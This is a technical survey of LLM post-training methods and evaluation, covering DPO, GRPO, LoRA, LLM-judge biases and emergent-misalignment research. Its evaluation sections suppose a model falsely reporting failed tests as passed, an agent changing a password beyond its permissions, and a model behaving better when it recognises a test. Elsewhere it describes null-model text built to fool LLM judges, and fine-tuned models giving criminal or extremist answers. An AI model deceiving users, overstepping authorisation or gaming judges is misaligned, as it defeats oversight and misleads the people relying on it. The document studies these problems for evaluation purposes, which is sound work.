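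In the original DPO experiments, which used models of up to 6 billion parameters, DPO controlled the sentiment of text better than PPO and matched or beat it on summarization and single-turn dialogue. *A Technical Survey of Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Large Language Models* (2025) attributes this advantage largely to DPO solving the constrained problem analytically, while PPO relies on noisy estimates. This explanation overstates what the algebra achieves, because the algebra produces the loss but the policy still has to learn from a fixed and limited set of comparisons.

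### GRPO and rewards that a program can check

GRPO, introduced in *DeepSeekMath* (2024), a paper on mathematical reasoning from the Chinese company DeepSeek, keeps the reinforcement learning and drops only the value model. PPO's value model is typically about as large as the policy. It is also hard to train, because it has to predict the final reward at every token, while the reward model usually scores only the finished response. *DeepSeekMath* instead samples 64 responses to each question from the policy and uses their average reward as the prediction. Every token in a response gets the same advantage, which is the response's group-standardized score, as explained in the section on data. GRPO keeps PPO's clipping and its penalty for moving away from the reference model, but subtracts the penalty from the objective instead of from the reward.

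*DeepSeekMath* used GRPO with a trained reward model, although GRPO is now closely associated with rewards that a program computes. The reward model learned from judgments of whether answers were correct. A program can make these judgments directly, by comparing the final answer to a mathematics problem with the known answer or by running tests on code. Training on rewards that a program computes this way is called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR).

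When a correct answer earns a reward of 1 and a wrong one 0, a group of four with one correct answer gives that answer an advantage of about 1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. If two are correct, each correct answer gets an advantage of 1 and each wrong one −1. The policy learns nothing from a group with equal rewards, so *Reasoning Curriculum* (2025) uses DAPO, a variant of GRPO that keeps only groups with at least one correct and one incorrect answer.

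*Reasoning Curriculum* also omits the penalty for leaving the reference model, to encourage exploration, and so does *Implicit Hierarchical GRPO* (2026). This makes sense if the penalty's main purpose is to keep the policy where the reward model is reliable, because a program that compares answers is just as accurate for an unusual solution as for an ordinary one. But such a program does not preserve the model's polite tone or the variety of its answers, which were also reasons for the penalty.

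A checked reward also depends only on the final answer, so a lucky guess after faulty reasoning gets the same reward as a sound proof. *Improving Reasoning with Rollout Agreement for Group-Based Policy Optimization* (2026) tests a version of GRPO that also uses agreement among the responses in a group. On five mathematics benchmarks, this version scored an average of 6 percentage points higher than GRPO with the outcome reward alone. The 95% confidence interval runs from 1.6 to 10.6 points, so the gain is probably real but its size is very uncertain.

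### Current uses

The methods have largely settled into different jobs.

| Aim | Source of the training signal | Usual methods |
|---|---|---|
| Following instructions in the right format | Example responses | SFT |
| Helpful, harmless or well-written answers | Comparisons by people or by LLM judges | PPO or GRPO with a reward model; DPO and its variants |
| Correct mathematics and code | A program that checks the result | GRPO and its variants; sometimes PPO |

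Recent evidence consistently suggests that GRPO is the usual method for mathematics. *Reasoning Curriculum* attributes its popularity to its efficiency and the success of DeepSeek-R1, a 2025 reasoning model. According to Wang and colleagues in the rewritten Salesforce survey, DeepSeek-R1 showed that GRPO with a reward for correct results could produce long step-by-step reasoning in a base model that had been given no examples of it. By October 2026, a paper proposing a new method for mathematical reasoning would use GRPO as the baseline.

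No single method dominates training on preferences in the same way. Song names PPO, DPO and GRPO as the three foundational methods of alignment tuning. Monteiro Paes and colleagues tested PPO and GRPO on safety and on summaries, so GRPO is not used only for mathematics. In both tasks, both methods gained substantially less reward than is theoretically possible for a policy at the same distance from the base model. Best-of-N, a much simpler procedure that generates N responses and returns the one with the highest score, came close to the limit. It needs little setup but takes a lot of computation to run, because it has to generate N responses to every question a user asks.

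Preference judgments increasingly come from models. *LLM Post-Training* (2025) describes reinforcement learning from AI feedback, in which a capable language model labels the preferences and developers train a reward model on those labels. The rest of the procedure is the same as in RLHF.

This account comes from research papers and surveys, whose experiments often use small models. The paper on agreement within groups, for example, compares 1.5-billion-parameter models. The rewritten Salesforce survey credits RLHF for GPT-4, Claude and Gemini, but a survey is a second-hand source on what companies do. The table is better evidence of what researchers compare and publish than of the mixture used to train any commercial model.

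### How surveys divide the training stage

The Huawei survey by Wang and colleagues divides training beyond plain SFT into online, offline and parameter-efficient methods. As with data, online and offline methods differ in whether the policy generates the responses itself, so PPO counts as online and DPO as offline. Some of the offline methods it describes need no new loss. One puts "Assistant GPT4:" before good responses and "Assistant GPT3:" before poor ones, then applies ordinary SFT, so the model learns what distinguishes the two.

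Whether training is online or offline is a useful first question for a team planning its hardware, and there is evidence that it also affects the result. *DeepSeekMath* compared two ways of repeatedly fine-tuning a model on its own correct answers. The offline version used answers from the initial model, while the online version used answers from the current model. The two did about equally well early on, but the online version was clearly better later, because by then the current model's answers were quite different from the initial model's.

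The Salesforce survey of 2024 has four main topics: the reward model, feedback, reinforcement learning and optimization. Wang and colleagues split these into 13 finer questions, such as whether the reward model is a separate network and whether the feedback comes from people or from AI, and answer them for 33 methods in one table. InstructGPT and DPO have the same entries in 11 of the 13 columns, and differ only in whether the reward model is explicit and whether the policy learns from responses it generates during training. The Huawei survey puts the two methods under different headings, so a reader could easily take them for competing methods with little in common.

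The two surveys also use "online" differently. The Huawei survey classes InstructGPT's method as online because the policy keeps generating responses. The Salesforce survey's table marks it as offline because the reward model is trained on a fixed collection of comparisons. A separate column, on-policy or off-policy, records whether the policy itself generates the responses. A reader who combines lists from both surveys has to check each entry.

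The table at least has a column for whether feedback comes from humans or AI. The entry is "Human" for 29 of the 33 methods, but the table doesn't specify which humans. It also has no column for rewards that a program checks and no row for GRPO, although *DeepSeekMath* had introduced it five months earlier.

In the rewritten version, three chapters on such rewards come before those on RLHF and DPO. Wang and colleagues organize them with a formula from *DeepSeekMath*, in which nearly every method makes the same kind of update, multiplied by a coefficient for each token. The coefficient is always 1 for SFT. For fine-tuning on a model's own correct answers, it is 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if not. For GRPO, it is mainly the advantage, which can be negative, so the policy also learns what to avoid. The three chapters cover where the prompts come from, where the responses come from and how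 each method sets the coefficient.

This division is the most precise of the three and makes methods with very different names easy to compare, but it shows the least about what the training is for. A coefficient of 1.73 looks the same in the formula whether it came from a program checking arithmetic or a nurse comparing two pieces of medical advice.

### Why LoRA is in an alignment survey

The Huawei survey's third group, parameter-efficient training, contains methods that change only a small part of a model. The best known is low-rank adaptation, or LoRA. A layer in a language model multiplies its input x by a large matrix of parameters, W₀. LoRA leaves W₀ as it is and adds the product of two thin matrices:

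h = W₀x + BAx

W₀ has d rows and k columns, B has d rows and r columns, and A has r rows and k columns, where r is much smaller than d and k. Training changes only A and B. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, full fine-tuning adjusts about 16.8 million numbers, while LoRA with r set to 8 adjusts 65,536, or about 0.4% as many. A later version, QLoRA, also stores the frozen parameters at lower precision, which makes it possible to fine-tune a 65-billion-parameter model on a single GPU with 48 gigabytes of memory.

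LoRA has no inherent connection to human preferences. It works with the SFT loss, the DPO loss or any other, and it could equally well be used to teach a model legal vocabulary or to remove its refusals. It can also be combined with methods from the other two groups, as when a team runs DPO, an offline method, with LoRA, a parameter-efficient one.

The survey includes LoRA because the chapter covers solutions to the engineering difficulties of SFT and RLHF, one of which was that SFT uses many resources. This was an obstacle for university groups in 2023. Alpaca-LoRA reproduced Alpaca on one graphics processor, and without such methods many researchers could not have trained a chat model. LoRA belongs in a practical guide, but making it a branch of an alignment taxonomy is misleading because it suggests that saving memory is a way of making a model fit what people want.

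Wang and colleagues also present parameter-efficient training as a way to reduce the data needed, but none of the results they cite in that part of the survey shows this. They do report that, given the same instructions, models trained with LoRA performed worse than fully fine-tuned ones. With a limited budget, applying LoRA to a larger model worked better than collecting more instructions.

The 2024 Salesforce survey has no heading for LoRA, but it does discuss memory. Keeping a reference model loaded takes a lot of memory, and some methods, such as SimPO, do without one. This also removes the explicit penalty for moving away from the reference model, so SimPO changes the training objective as well as saving memory. SimPO therefore belongs in a taxonomy of alignment methods for a reason that doesn't apply to LoRA.

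## Evaluating the trained model

The Huawei survey's third main chapter covers how to measure how well the training worked. Wang and colleagues first describe benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test questions, and then the people or models that grade the answers. Closed-set benchmarks limit the possible answers to each question, for example to four options, while open-ended benchmarks have no standard answers.

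### Questions with a right answer

The survey groups closed-set benchmarks into general knowledge, reasoning and coding. Its main example for knowledge is MMLU, which covers 57 subjects from elementary to professional level. Chinese counterparts such as C-Eval and AGIEval draw on exams such as those for university entrance and law. GSM8K tests arithmetic, and HumanEval consists of Python programming problems with test cases, so a computer can check the answers.

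These three headings have little to do with what people prefer. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) classes MMLU, GSM8K and HumanEval as tests of pretrained models' core abilities. It points out that users strongly prefer chat models to the base models they are built on, but that MMLU scores don't effectively distinguish the two.

Researchers compared LLaMA-13B, a base model, with Vicuna-13B, the same model fine-tuned on conversations. They first asked both an MMLU question about what happens to the money supply if the US Federal Reserve buys bonds, and both answered that it increases. They then asked for three examples of how this affects daily life. LLaMA's first example was that the money supply increases, its second was that the money supply increases while the discount rate falls, and its third was much the same. Vicuna discussed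 interest rates, inflation and jobs. A benchmark that included only the first question would not measure this difference, which is the one that matters to the user.

There are still two good reasons to include closed-set tests in an alignment survey. First, if alignment means meeting human expectations, competence is part of it, since a user who asks for a program expects it to work. Second, alignment tuning can damage skills, as OpenAI found with InstructGPT, so developers have to check for this. The change in score from the base model is the useful measure for that check, because an MMLU score by itself probably reflects pretraining more than anything done afterwards.

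Even that comparison depends on how the test is scored. Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on post-training, describes two common methods. In log-likelihood scoring, a program compares the probabilities the model gives to the possible answers, without the model writing anything. In exact match, the model writes a reply and the program checks whether it contains the right answer. The question about bonds ended with an instruction to output the answer only. Vicuna gave option A, but LLaMA wrote a sentence without naming an option. An exact-match program looking for the letter would mark LLaMA wrong, although the sentence is right, while log-likelihood scoring might well give it the point. So MMLU can test instruction-following, but only when it is scored by exact match. Log-likelihood scoring is more common for base models and exact match is standard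 after post-training, so published scores for a base model and its chat version may not be comparable.

Small differences between models' scores mean little. Lambert reports that the developers of the open model Olmo 3 repeated evaluations under constant conditions and found standard deviations of 0.25 to 1.5 points on most of them. Changing the prompt can shift a score by more than that. Test questions also get into training data. The developers of Tülu 3, another open model, found that HumanEval overlapped with a popular dataset of programming instructions, and that TruthfulQA, a test of truthfulness, overlapped with the preference dataset UltraFeedback.

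### Questions without a right answer

Most requests to a chatbot have no single correct answer, so early open-ended benchmarks such as Vicuna-80 had a person or a model compare several models' answers to a small set of questions. According to Wang and colleagues, this worked for a handful of models but made it hard to add new ones fairly. AlpacaEval solves the problem by comparing every model with the same reference model and reporting its win rate, the percentage of comparisons it wins. MT-Bench has 80 questions with follow-ups. One asks for a travel blog post about Hawaii and then for a rewrite in which every sentence starts with the letter A. FLASK labels each of 1,700 items from 120 datasets with the skills it requires, from a list of 12, so that a model gets a score for each skill instead of one overall score.

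Human graders can rate each answer separately, for example on a four-level scale from acceptable to unacceptable. As with preference data, though, many researchers prefer pairwise judging, in which the grader sees two answers and picks the better one. To rank many models, they often use the Elo system from chess, which raises a player's score after a win and lowers it after a loss. In the usual version, a player with a 100-point lead is expected to win about 64% of the time. Zheng and colleagues built the best-known source of such votes, Chatbot Arena, where users put a question to two anonymous models, vote, and only then learn which models they were. The site collected about 30,000 votes in its first month.

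Votes come in slowly and expert graders are expensive, so researchers turned to LLM judges, which also label preference data for training. Zheng and colleagues found that GPT-4 agreed with human graders in over 80% of cases, about as often as the humans agreed with one another. This result led researchers to accept LLM judges, but the figure is an average. A judge can agree with people on most pairs and still always make the same mistake on one kind of pair, and a developer who trains a model to win will eventually find that kind.

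In one example from mathematics, GPT-4 judged pairs of answers to ten questions, with each pair shown in both orders. It called a wrong answer correct in 14 of the 20 trials, including on some problems it could solve when asked directly. Asking it to reason step by step reduced the failures to 6. Giving it a reference solution reduced them to 3, though the question is then no longer open-ended.

### Order, length and self-preference

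LLM judges often prefer an answer because of where it appears. To measure this position bias, Zheng and colleagues had GPT-3.5 answer each opening question of MT-Bench twice, which gave them pairs of very similar answers. They then showed each pair to three judges in both orders. GPT-4 gave a consistent verdict in 65% of cases, GPT-3.5 in 46% and an early version of Claude in 24%. Claude chose the first answer in 75% of cases, whichever it was. The test is hard, because even people sometimes could not tell the answers apart. The bias should matter less when one answer is clearly better.

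Suppose a judge compares responses from models A and B to many questions and never declares a tie. A wins 70% of the comparisons when its response comes first and 45% when it comes second.

| Quantity | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Balanced win rate of A | (70 + 45) / 2 | 57.5% |
| Order effect | 70 − 45 | 25 points |

A developer will report a clear win for A if A always comes first, and a loss if it always comes second. Averaging over both orders gives A a modest lead.

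Zheng and colleagues use a stricter rule, under which A wins a question only if the judge prefers it in both orders, and a split verdict counts as a tie. If every split verdict in the example favors whichever response comes first, A wins 45% of the questions, B wins 30% and 25% are ties. Counting each tie as half a win always gives the same win rate as before, which is 57.5% here. Leaving the ties out gives 45 / 75, or 60%. Two teams with identical data can therefore publish different win rates, so a survey that lists them in one column should say how each team treated ties.

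Researchers can also estimate the order effect directly. *DIAL* (2026), a paper on correcting LLM judges, points to extensions of the Bradley-Terry model that include the display order. In the simplest one, the log-odds of A winning are q + d when A comes first and q − d when it comes second, where q is A's advantage in quality and d is the advantage of being shown first. The log-odds of 70% are about 0.85 and those of 45% about −0.20, so q is about 0.32 and d about 0.52. In this example, the display order affects the result more than the difference in quality does.

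Swapping the order of two answers does not correct biases unrelated to position, such as a preference for longer answers. To test for this preference, Zheng and colleagues took 23 answers that contained a numbered list and inserted a reworded copy of the list above the original, which made the answers longer without adding information. GPT-3.5 and Claude preferred the padded version in 91% of cases, compared with 9% for GPT-4. Wang and colleagues cite a more worrying result, in which LLM judges preferred answers with factual errors to answers that were merely short or ungrammatical. The same study proposed separate ratings for accuracy, helpfulness and language, which at least make such a trade-off visible.

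The evidence that model judges favor their own answers is more mixed than surveys suggest. Wang and colleagues write that Zheng and colleagues discovered this bias, but Zheng and colleagues concluded that they had too little data to decide. GPT-4 gave itself a 10% higher win rate than human graders did, and Claude gave itself a 25% higher one. However, GPT-3.5 did not favor itself, and GPT-4 and Claude also favored some other models.

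Later work found large differences between judges. *UDA* (2025) tested judges on Arena-Hard, a benchmark of 500 difficult questions. Some models overrated their own answers by as much as 90% relative to other judges, and others underrated theirs by as much as 38%. Comparing a model's ratings with those of other judges cannot separate bias from quality, since a model that rates its own answers highly may have written better ones. *Who Judges Matters* (2026), which studies judges that favor models from their own family, also treats adjusting for quality as central.

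*Beyond the Surface* (2025) makes such an adjustment by comparing each verdict with a trusted "gold" judgment of the same answers. Some apparent self-preference then turns out to be deserved, probably including that of a 72-billion-parameter Qwen model. The remaining bias is no worse in post-trained models than in base models, so alignment tuning doesn't seem to be the main cause. It is also weaker in larger models, whereas *UDA* describes self-preference as often stronger in larger, more capable models. The papers may disagree because they measure self-preference differently, since a strong model is more often right when it prefers its own answer.

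### Winning without answering

AlpacaEval 2.0, Arena-Hard-Auto and MT-Bench all use LLM judges, and a high score on them is good publicity for a new model. In *Cheating Automatic LLM Benchmarks*, Zheng, Pang and colleagues (2024) tested how far someone could exploit this by submitting "null models", programs that return the same text whatever the question. (This is a different Zheng from the one behind MT-Bench.) A version of GPT-4 was the judge for all three benchmarks. They assumed that a cheat could not see the test questions, so they prepared their text with a separate public set.

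| Benchmark | Questions | Null model | Best verified model, October 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2.0, win rate adjusted for length | 805 | 86.5% | 57.5% |
| Arena-Hard-Auto, win rate | 500 | 83.0% | 82.6% |
| MT-Bench, score out of 10 | 80 | 9.55 | 8.96 |

A person would have given these answers no credit. Texts that merely claimed to be excellent won less than 1% of comparisons on AlpacaEval 2.0. The text that succeeded was written specifically to confuse the judge. The benchmark's developers had added an adjustment for length to make it fairer, but this helped the null model because its answer was short. Without the adjustment, the null model's win rate was 76.9%.

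Even a glance at a null model's output would show that it isn't a useful assistant. The experiment doesn't suggest that the models on these leaderboards cheated, but it does show that a high win rate isn't sufficient evidence that a model answered the questions. Anyone who relies on such a score should therefore read some of the answers.

### When the judge is related to the training data

A model can also gain an unfair, unintended advantage if its judge is related to the model that wrote its training data. Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) named their paper, *Preference Leakage*, after this effect. They had GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 and Llama 3.3 each answer the same 30,000 prompts, and fine-tuned copies of two smaller base models, Mistral-7B and Qwen-2.5-14B, on each set of answers. They then compared these "student" models in pairs, using the models that had written the training data as judges.

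The preference leakage score measures how much judges favor their own students. Suppose the GPT-4o judge picks GPT-4o's student over Gemini's in 60% of comparisons, and the Gemini judge picks it in only 40%. Each student's average win rate across the two judges is 50%, and its own judge puts it 10 points higher. Ten is 20% of 50, so the score is 20%. With Mistral students, the actual score for GPT-4o and Gemini was 28.7% on Arena-Hard and 18.4% on AlpacaEval 2.0.

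Li and colleagues describe leakage as widespread, but GPT-4o and Llama are an exception, whose average scores were −0.1% with Mistral students and 1.7% with Qwen students. Leakage may still be present in this pair, because the score measures only disagreement between the two judges. If GPT-4o and Llama favor the same style, both could overrate both students and the score would still be close to zero.

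The researchers then varied the link between the judge and the data, using Mistral students and the GPT-4o and Gemini pair. The scores are averages over the two benchmarks.

| Link between the judge and the model that wrote the training data | Leakage score |
|---|---|
| Same model | 23.6% |
| The writer had itself been trained on the judge's answers | 19.3% with the same prompts, 22.3% with new ones |
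| Different models from the same series | 8.9% |
| Same family, different series | 2.8% |

The leakage seems to come mostly from style. When another model rewrote the answers to remove their characteristic style but keep their content, the score for GPT and Gemini fell from 17.5% to 9.0%. The training method also matters. The score was 5.2% with DPO, for which GPT-4o and Gemini only chose between responses and wrote none for the student to copy. When asked to recognize their students' answers, the judges did about as well as guessing, but a small classifier could tell which of the three students had written an answer 82% of the time.

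In practice the effect may be modest. The three Vicuna models were trained on ChatGPT conversations. On average, they rank 1.33 places higher on AlpacaEval 2.0, where GPT-4 is the judge, than on a leaderboard based on human votes. Three models are too few for much confidence in that number.

Song mentions using a judge from another model family as a remedy for family bias. To apply this remedy to preference leakage, a developer has to know which family the training data came from, and companies often do not disclose this. The pipeline outline makes preference leakage easy to miss because the leakage depends on how the judge is related to the source of the instructions, and the outline covers the two in separate chapters.

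### What developers' alignment assessments ask

Benchmarks tend to follow what developers are trying to improve. Lambert describes an early period of chat benchmarks such as MT-Bench, followed by broader collections that added mathematics, coding and safety. The current period focuses on difficult reasoning and tool use, and his examples from it test expert knowledge, software engineering and competition mathematics. These are much harder than MMLU and GSM8K, but they still fit under the three headings that Wang and colleagues used in 2023.

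Developers' alignment assessments of their own models in 2025 and 2026 raise three questions that have no heading in the Huawei chapter. The first is whether the model deceives people. Suppose a user asks a model to fix a program and run the tests. The tests fail, but the model reports that they passed. A judge that sees only this report and an honest one has reason to prefer the false report, because it describes what the user wanted. To catch the lie, an evaluator needs a record of the model's actions as well as its final report.

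An evaluation can also test whether a model stays within its authorization. This hardly came up when chatbots could only write replies, but it matters for agents, which are models that can use tools such as a file system or a web browser. An agent with permission to repair one file may finish faster by changing a password it was never asked to touch. A test that checks only the repaired file would count this as a success. Evaluators usually run agents in a sandbox, a closed environment with its own files and rules, and Lambert warns that every part of this setup affects the score. To test authorization, the setup must also include something forbidden that the agent is able to do.

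The third question is whether a model behaves differently when it recognizes a test, which researchers call evaluation awareness. All the benchmarks in this section rely on the assumption that a model behaves similarly in tests and in use. Suppose a model oversteps its permissions in 10% of real tasks but never does so when it recognizes a test. If it recognizes 80% of the tests, evaluators will measure a rate of 2%. If the next version recognizes 95% of them, they will measure 0.5%, even if its behavior in real tasks is the same. Evaluators therefore can't tell whether a falling rate of bad behavior is an improvement unless they also know how often the model recognized the tests. Wang and colleagues had little reason to consider this in 2023, since a model still has to do the arithmetic in an arithmetic test even if it recognizes the test.

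A model can do well on the benchmarks in the Huawei chapter and still be unfit for release. For example, a new version might beat its predecessor on MMLU and MT-Bench but sometimes exceed its permissions when working as an agent. Neither benchmark could detect this, because neither includes tasks where the model has limited permissions.

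## How to place a paper or a model in the three stages

Almost every alignment paper collects some data, trains a model and reports scores, so almost every paper touches all three stages. To place one, a reader has to work out which stage it changes. This procedure usually works:

1. State the contribution in one sentence that says what is new and what it replaces.
2. For each stage, ask whether the new system differs from its baseline there.
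3. Give the paper a label for every stage that differs. If several differ at once, note that the results can't separate them.
4. Write down anything important that fits no stage.

AlpaGasus differs from Alpaca only in the instructions it was trained on, so it belongs in the data stage. A team can run DPO and PPO on the same preference pairs, so DPO belongs in the training stage. MT-Bench is a benchmark and belongs in the evaluation stage.

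Step 4 is for papers that would be misplaced if sorted by their methods. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) is about how what people write about AI affects the alignment of models trained on it. Its alignment tuning follows the recipe of Olmo 3, an open model family from the Allen Institute for AI, using 2.1 million SFT examples and 150,000 preference pairs for DPO. Sorting by method would place the paper under SFT and DPO, but it borrowed both parts, and its own contribution concerns pretraining, which has no heading in the Huawei survey.

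### Recounting the table of aligned models

Every finished model has training data, a training method and usually some test results, so placing a model means filling in a row instead of choosing a label. Wang and colleagues did this for the 27 models in the Huawei survey's table. Their training column contains these entries:

| Training method | Models |
|---|---|
| Plain SFT | 18 |
| LoRA or QLoRA | 4 |
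| Revision (learning from corrected answers) | 2 |
| Language (quality labels in words) | 2 |
| Ranking | 1 |

None of the 27 models used PPO or DPO, although the training chapter explains both. The four LoRA models presumably used the SFT loss on fewer parameters, and the survey describes the revision and language methods as ways of teaching preferences through SFT. Wombat, which learned from ranked responses, is therefore the only model whose loss compares one response with another. The table omits InstructGPT and ChatGPT, which the survey's introduction praises for understanding instructions much better than earlier models.

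Only four of the 27 models have a recorded test of honesty or harmlessness. UltraLLaMA and Dromedary were tested on TruthfulQA, and Lion and Stable Alignment on HHH, which checks whether answers are helpful, honest and harmless. The true number may be slightly higher, since the table lists a broad collection of tests for Dolly and LaMini-LM without itemizing it. Language models graded the answers of 19 models. Wombat's training data included a preference dataset called "Helpful and Harmless", but its row lists only an evaluation by GPT-4 on the 80 general questions of Vicuna-80.

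A model therefore counts as aligned in the table if it has been fine-tuned on instructions, usually by imitation, even if no one has checked its honesty. Phi-1, which has at most 1.3 billion parameters, qualifies on this basis. It was trained on synthetic textbooks and Python code, and its row lists a programming benchmark and grading by GPT-4. Phi-1 and WizardCoder would fit equally well in a survey of code generation.

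The table's rows don't support many comparisons either. Alpaca and LLaMA-GPT4 both started from the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA and used SFT. Alpaca's responses came from OpenAI's text-davinci-003, and some of LLaMA-GPT4's came from GPT-4. Alpaca's only listed evaluation is a check by its own developers, whereas LLaMA-GPT4 has comparisons by paid annotators and results on two benchmarks. Because both the data and the evaluation differ, the table can't show that GPT-4 wrote better training data.

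### Methods that cross a boundary

Reward-ranked fine-tuning (RAFT) is a simpler alternative to PPO. The current language model answers a large batch of prompts, a reward model ranks the answers, and the language model trains on the top 1/k of them with the SFT loss. With 1,000 prompts and k set to 10, it trains on the best 100 answers.

RAFT can count as data selection or training, depending on the baseline. It is data selection when compared with ordinary SFT, because it uses the same loss on different data. Compared with RLHF, it counts as training because it keeps the reward model but replaces the algorithm. A paper that uses both baselines should get both labels.

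When a survey allows only one label, selected examples count as a dataset if another team could get the same benefit from a published copy of them. If the selection has to be repeated as the model changes, it is part of the training method. Wang and colleagues put RAFT under online training, which agrees with this rule, and note that it also works offline with a growing set of instructions. They depart from the rule with Lion, which they discuss under data even though its developers also chose instructions according to how well the model in training answered them.

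Constitutional AI, which Anthropic introduced in 2022, uses a written list of principles in two phases. In the supervised phase, a model answers a prompt, criticizes its answer using one of the principles and revises the answer, and the developers fine-tune the model on the revised answers. In the reinforcement learning phase, a model uses the principles to choose between pairs of answers, and these choices are the preference data for training a reward model.

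Song puts the method under preference evaluation and describes the loop of criticism and revision as a way to generate preference labels. This merges two phases, since the loop produces responses for SFT and the preference labels come from later comparisons. SFT and RLHF already existed, so the method's main label under the procedure is data, which covers both the responses and the judgments. The principles don't fit any stage. If a developer replaced a principle about avoiding harm with one about obeying the company, and kept the same prompts, algorithms and benchmarks, the new model would have a different aim but the same labels.

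Surveys can place similar methods differently. Wang and colleagues discuss Dromedary's 16 written principles as a way to improve responses, while Song mentions them as a way to judge responses by several criteria.

In a self-rewarding model, the policy is also the judge. It answers prompts, scores its own answers and learns from the scores, and the updated model then answers and scores in the next round. The judging belongs to the data stage because the scores are used for training rather than to evaluate the finished model. But step 2 of the procedure fails here, since any change to the policy also changes the judge.

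Suppose the average score rises from 6 to 8 in one round. The answers may have improved, or the judge may be scoring more leniently. A developer can check by having the new model score the old answers again. If they now average 7.5, about 1.5 of the 2 points come from more lenient scoring and 0.5 from better answers. A developer could run a similar check with a frozen copy of the original judge.

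### Emergent misalignment

In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which a user asks for help with Python and the assistant supplies code with a security flaw, without mentioning it. The model then misbehaved on questions unrelated to programming, sometimes praising Nazis, lying about facts or giving dangerous medical advice. Betley's team called this emergent misalignment, meaning that fine-tuning on a narrow task makes a model misbehave broadly.

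GPT-4o rated each answer from 0 to 100 for alignment and for coherence. An answer counted as misaligned if its alignment score was below 30 and it was coherent enough to rule out gibberish. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) reports that 20% of the answers to eight selected questions were misaligned, compared with 6% of the answers to 48 questions that the researchers had fixed in advance, so the choice of questions alone more than tripled the rate.

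*Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) describes and reuses the experiment's two controls. In one, the assistant answered the same requests with secure code. In the other, it wrote the same insecure code, but the user had asked for it for a legitimate purpose, such as teaching a security course. Neither dataset made the model broadly misaligned on the standard questions. Because the second control changes only the prompt x and leaves every response y the same, the model apparently learns from the assistant's deception of the user, and not just from the code.

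Training data other than insecure code can also cause emergent misalignment. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI fine-tuned GPT-4o on wrong advice in eight fields, including health, law and car maintenance. When a user asked for ten ways to get money quickly, the model trained on bad car advice suggested robbing a bank and starting a Ponzi scheme. The researchers also produced the effect with reinforcement learning, by rewarding the reasoning model o3-mini for inaccurate answers, so it isn't limited to SFT.

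The OpenAI team found that 200 benign examples were enough to suppress the misalignment caused by insecure code. Dubiński and colleagues show that such a result depends on how the model is tested. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on mixtures of insecure code and ordinary helpful conversations. Even when 90% of the mixture was insecure code, the model gave misaligned answers to the standard questions less than 0.4% of the time. They then added an instruction to format the answer as a Python string, which made the questions look more like the training data. With this instruction, a model trained on a mixture with only 20% insecure code gave misaligned answers 22.3% of the time.

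Benign training after the insecure code worked better than mixing the two. After 10,000 benign examples, the rate of misaligned answers was close to zero on the standard questions and 0.41% with the Python instruction. GPT-4o without the fine-tuning gave none.

The largest recent follow-up is a benchmark called EMERGE. Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, fine-tuned eight open models on each of 13 datasets and tested them on up to 3,202 items. The items cover eight kinds of misbehavior, such as deception, discrimination and dangerous content. The researchers left out any item from the same subject area as the training data, since bad medical advice from a model that has learned to give it isn't a broad effect. For each behavior they calculated

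Δ = (r′ − r) / (1 − r)

where r is the rate of the behavior before fine-tuning and r′ is the rate afterwards. If a model deceives in 20% of cases before and 60% after, Δ is 0.4 / 0.8 = 0.5, which is half of the largest possible increase.

Averaged over behaviors and datasets, Δ ranged from 0.565 for Ministral-3-14B to 0.001 for Qwen3.8-27B, with no clear relationship to model size. Ministral also lost almost 7 percentage points on capability tests, so part of its score may reflect worse answers in general. LoRA training reached less of Qwen's unusual architecture, which may explain why Qwen hardly changed. The researchers ran each combination of model and dataset only once, so the variation between runs is unknown.

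The models trained on insecure code had an average misalignment rate of 0.00 on the original eight questions, so the best-known version of the effect did not appear by its original measure with these models and this training setup. Discrimination still increased on the broader test (Δ = 0.18). Models with the same rate on the eight questions often differed considerably in how they had changed, most of all in deception.

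Smaller replications also suggest that the effect is real but fragile. In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) alternated between risky and sound financial advice when training a Qwen model with 14 billion parameters. The model seemed to recover after only 40 sound examples and then to resist further bad advice. But the sound answers were much longer than the risky ones, and once the researchers made the lengths similar, they could misalign the recovered model again. Nadaf used the same model and found the original contrast missing or reversed. Training on insecure code led to 1.8 to 5.2% misaligned answers, and training on the version for teaching led to 4.5 to 8.0%.

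The starting model also matters. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) reports that a model's internal activity on a test question before the narrow fine-tuning could predict how well aligned its answer would be afterwards. Nadaf identified a pattern of activity in the original Qwen model that distinguishes reckless from careful speakers. Blocking this pattern while training on bad advice reduced misaligned answers from 27.7% to zero. But it also stopped the model from learning the bad advice, so it may simply have blocked the training.

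Step 2 of the procedure gives an unusual result for emergent misalignment, because changing any one of several things changes the effect:

| What changes | What stays the same | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| The user's reason for wanting insecure code | The code, the training method and the standard questions | GPT-4o's broad misalignment largely disappears |
| The format that the test prompt asks for | GPT-4o, fine-tuned on a mixture with 20% insecure code | Misaligned answers rise from under 0.4% to 22.3% |
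| The starting model | The datasets, the main training settings and the test items | Average Δ varies from 0.001 to 0.565 |

The effect is relevant to data, as a danger of flawed examples, and to evaluation, as a reason for broader tests, but neither stage fully explains it. The training data contain security flaws but nothing about Nazis, and the SFT loss falls as usual because the model is learning what the data contain. An evaluator who uses only the standard questions may find nothing wrong, and only someone who knows about the Python examples has a reason to request answers as Python strings. Because the effect belongs to the link between the stages, a survey should describe it once and refer to it from both chapters, and should do the same for preference leakage.

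### What stage-by-stage results can attribute

The best evidence about separate stages comes from open models whose developers release intermediate versions. Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) published the data, code and checkpoints for their whole development process with *Olmo 3*. The table gives results for the 7-billion-parameter model before any alignment tuning. The math and code scores are averages over several benchmarks.

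| Olmo 3 7B after | Math | Code | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining on 5.9 trillion tokens | 23.5 | 19.8 | 62.3 |
| Midtraining on another 100 billion | 59.8 | 31.9 | 66.9 |
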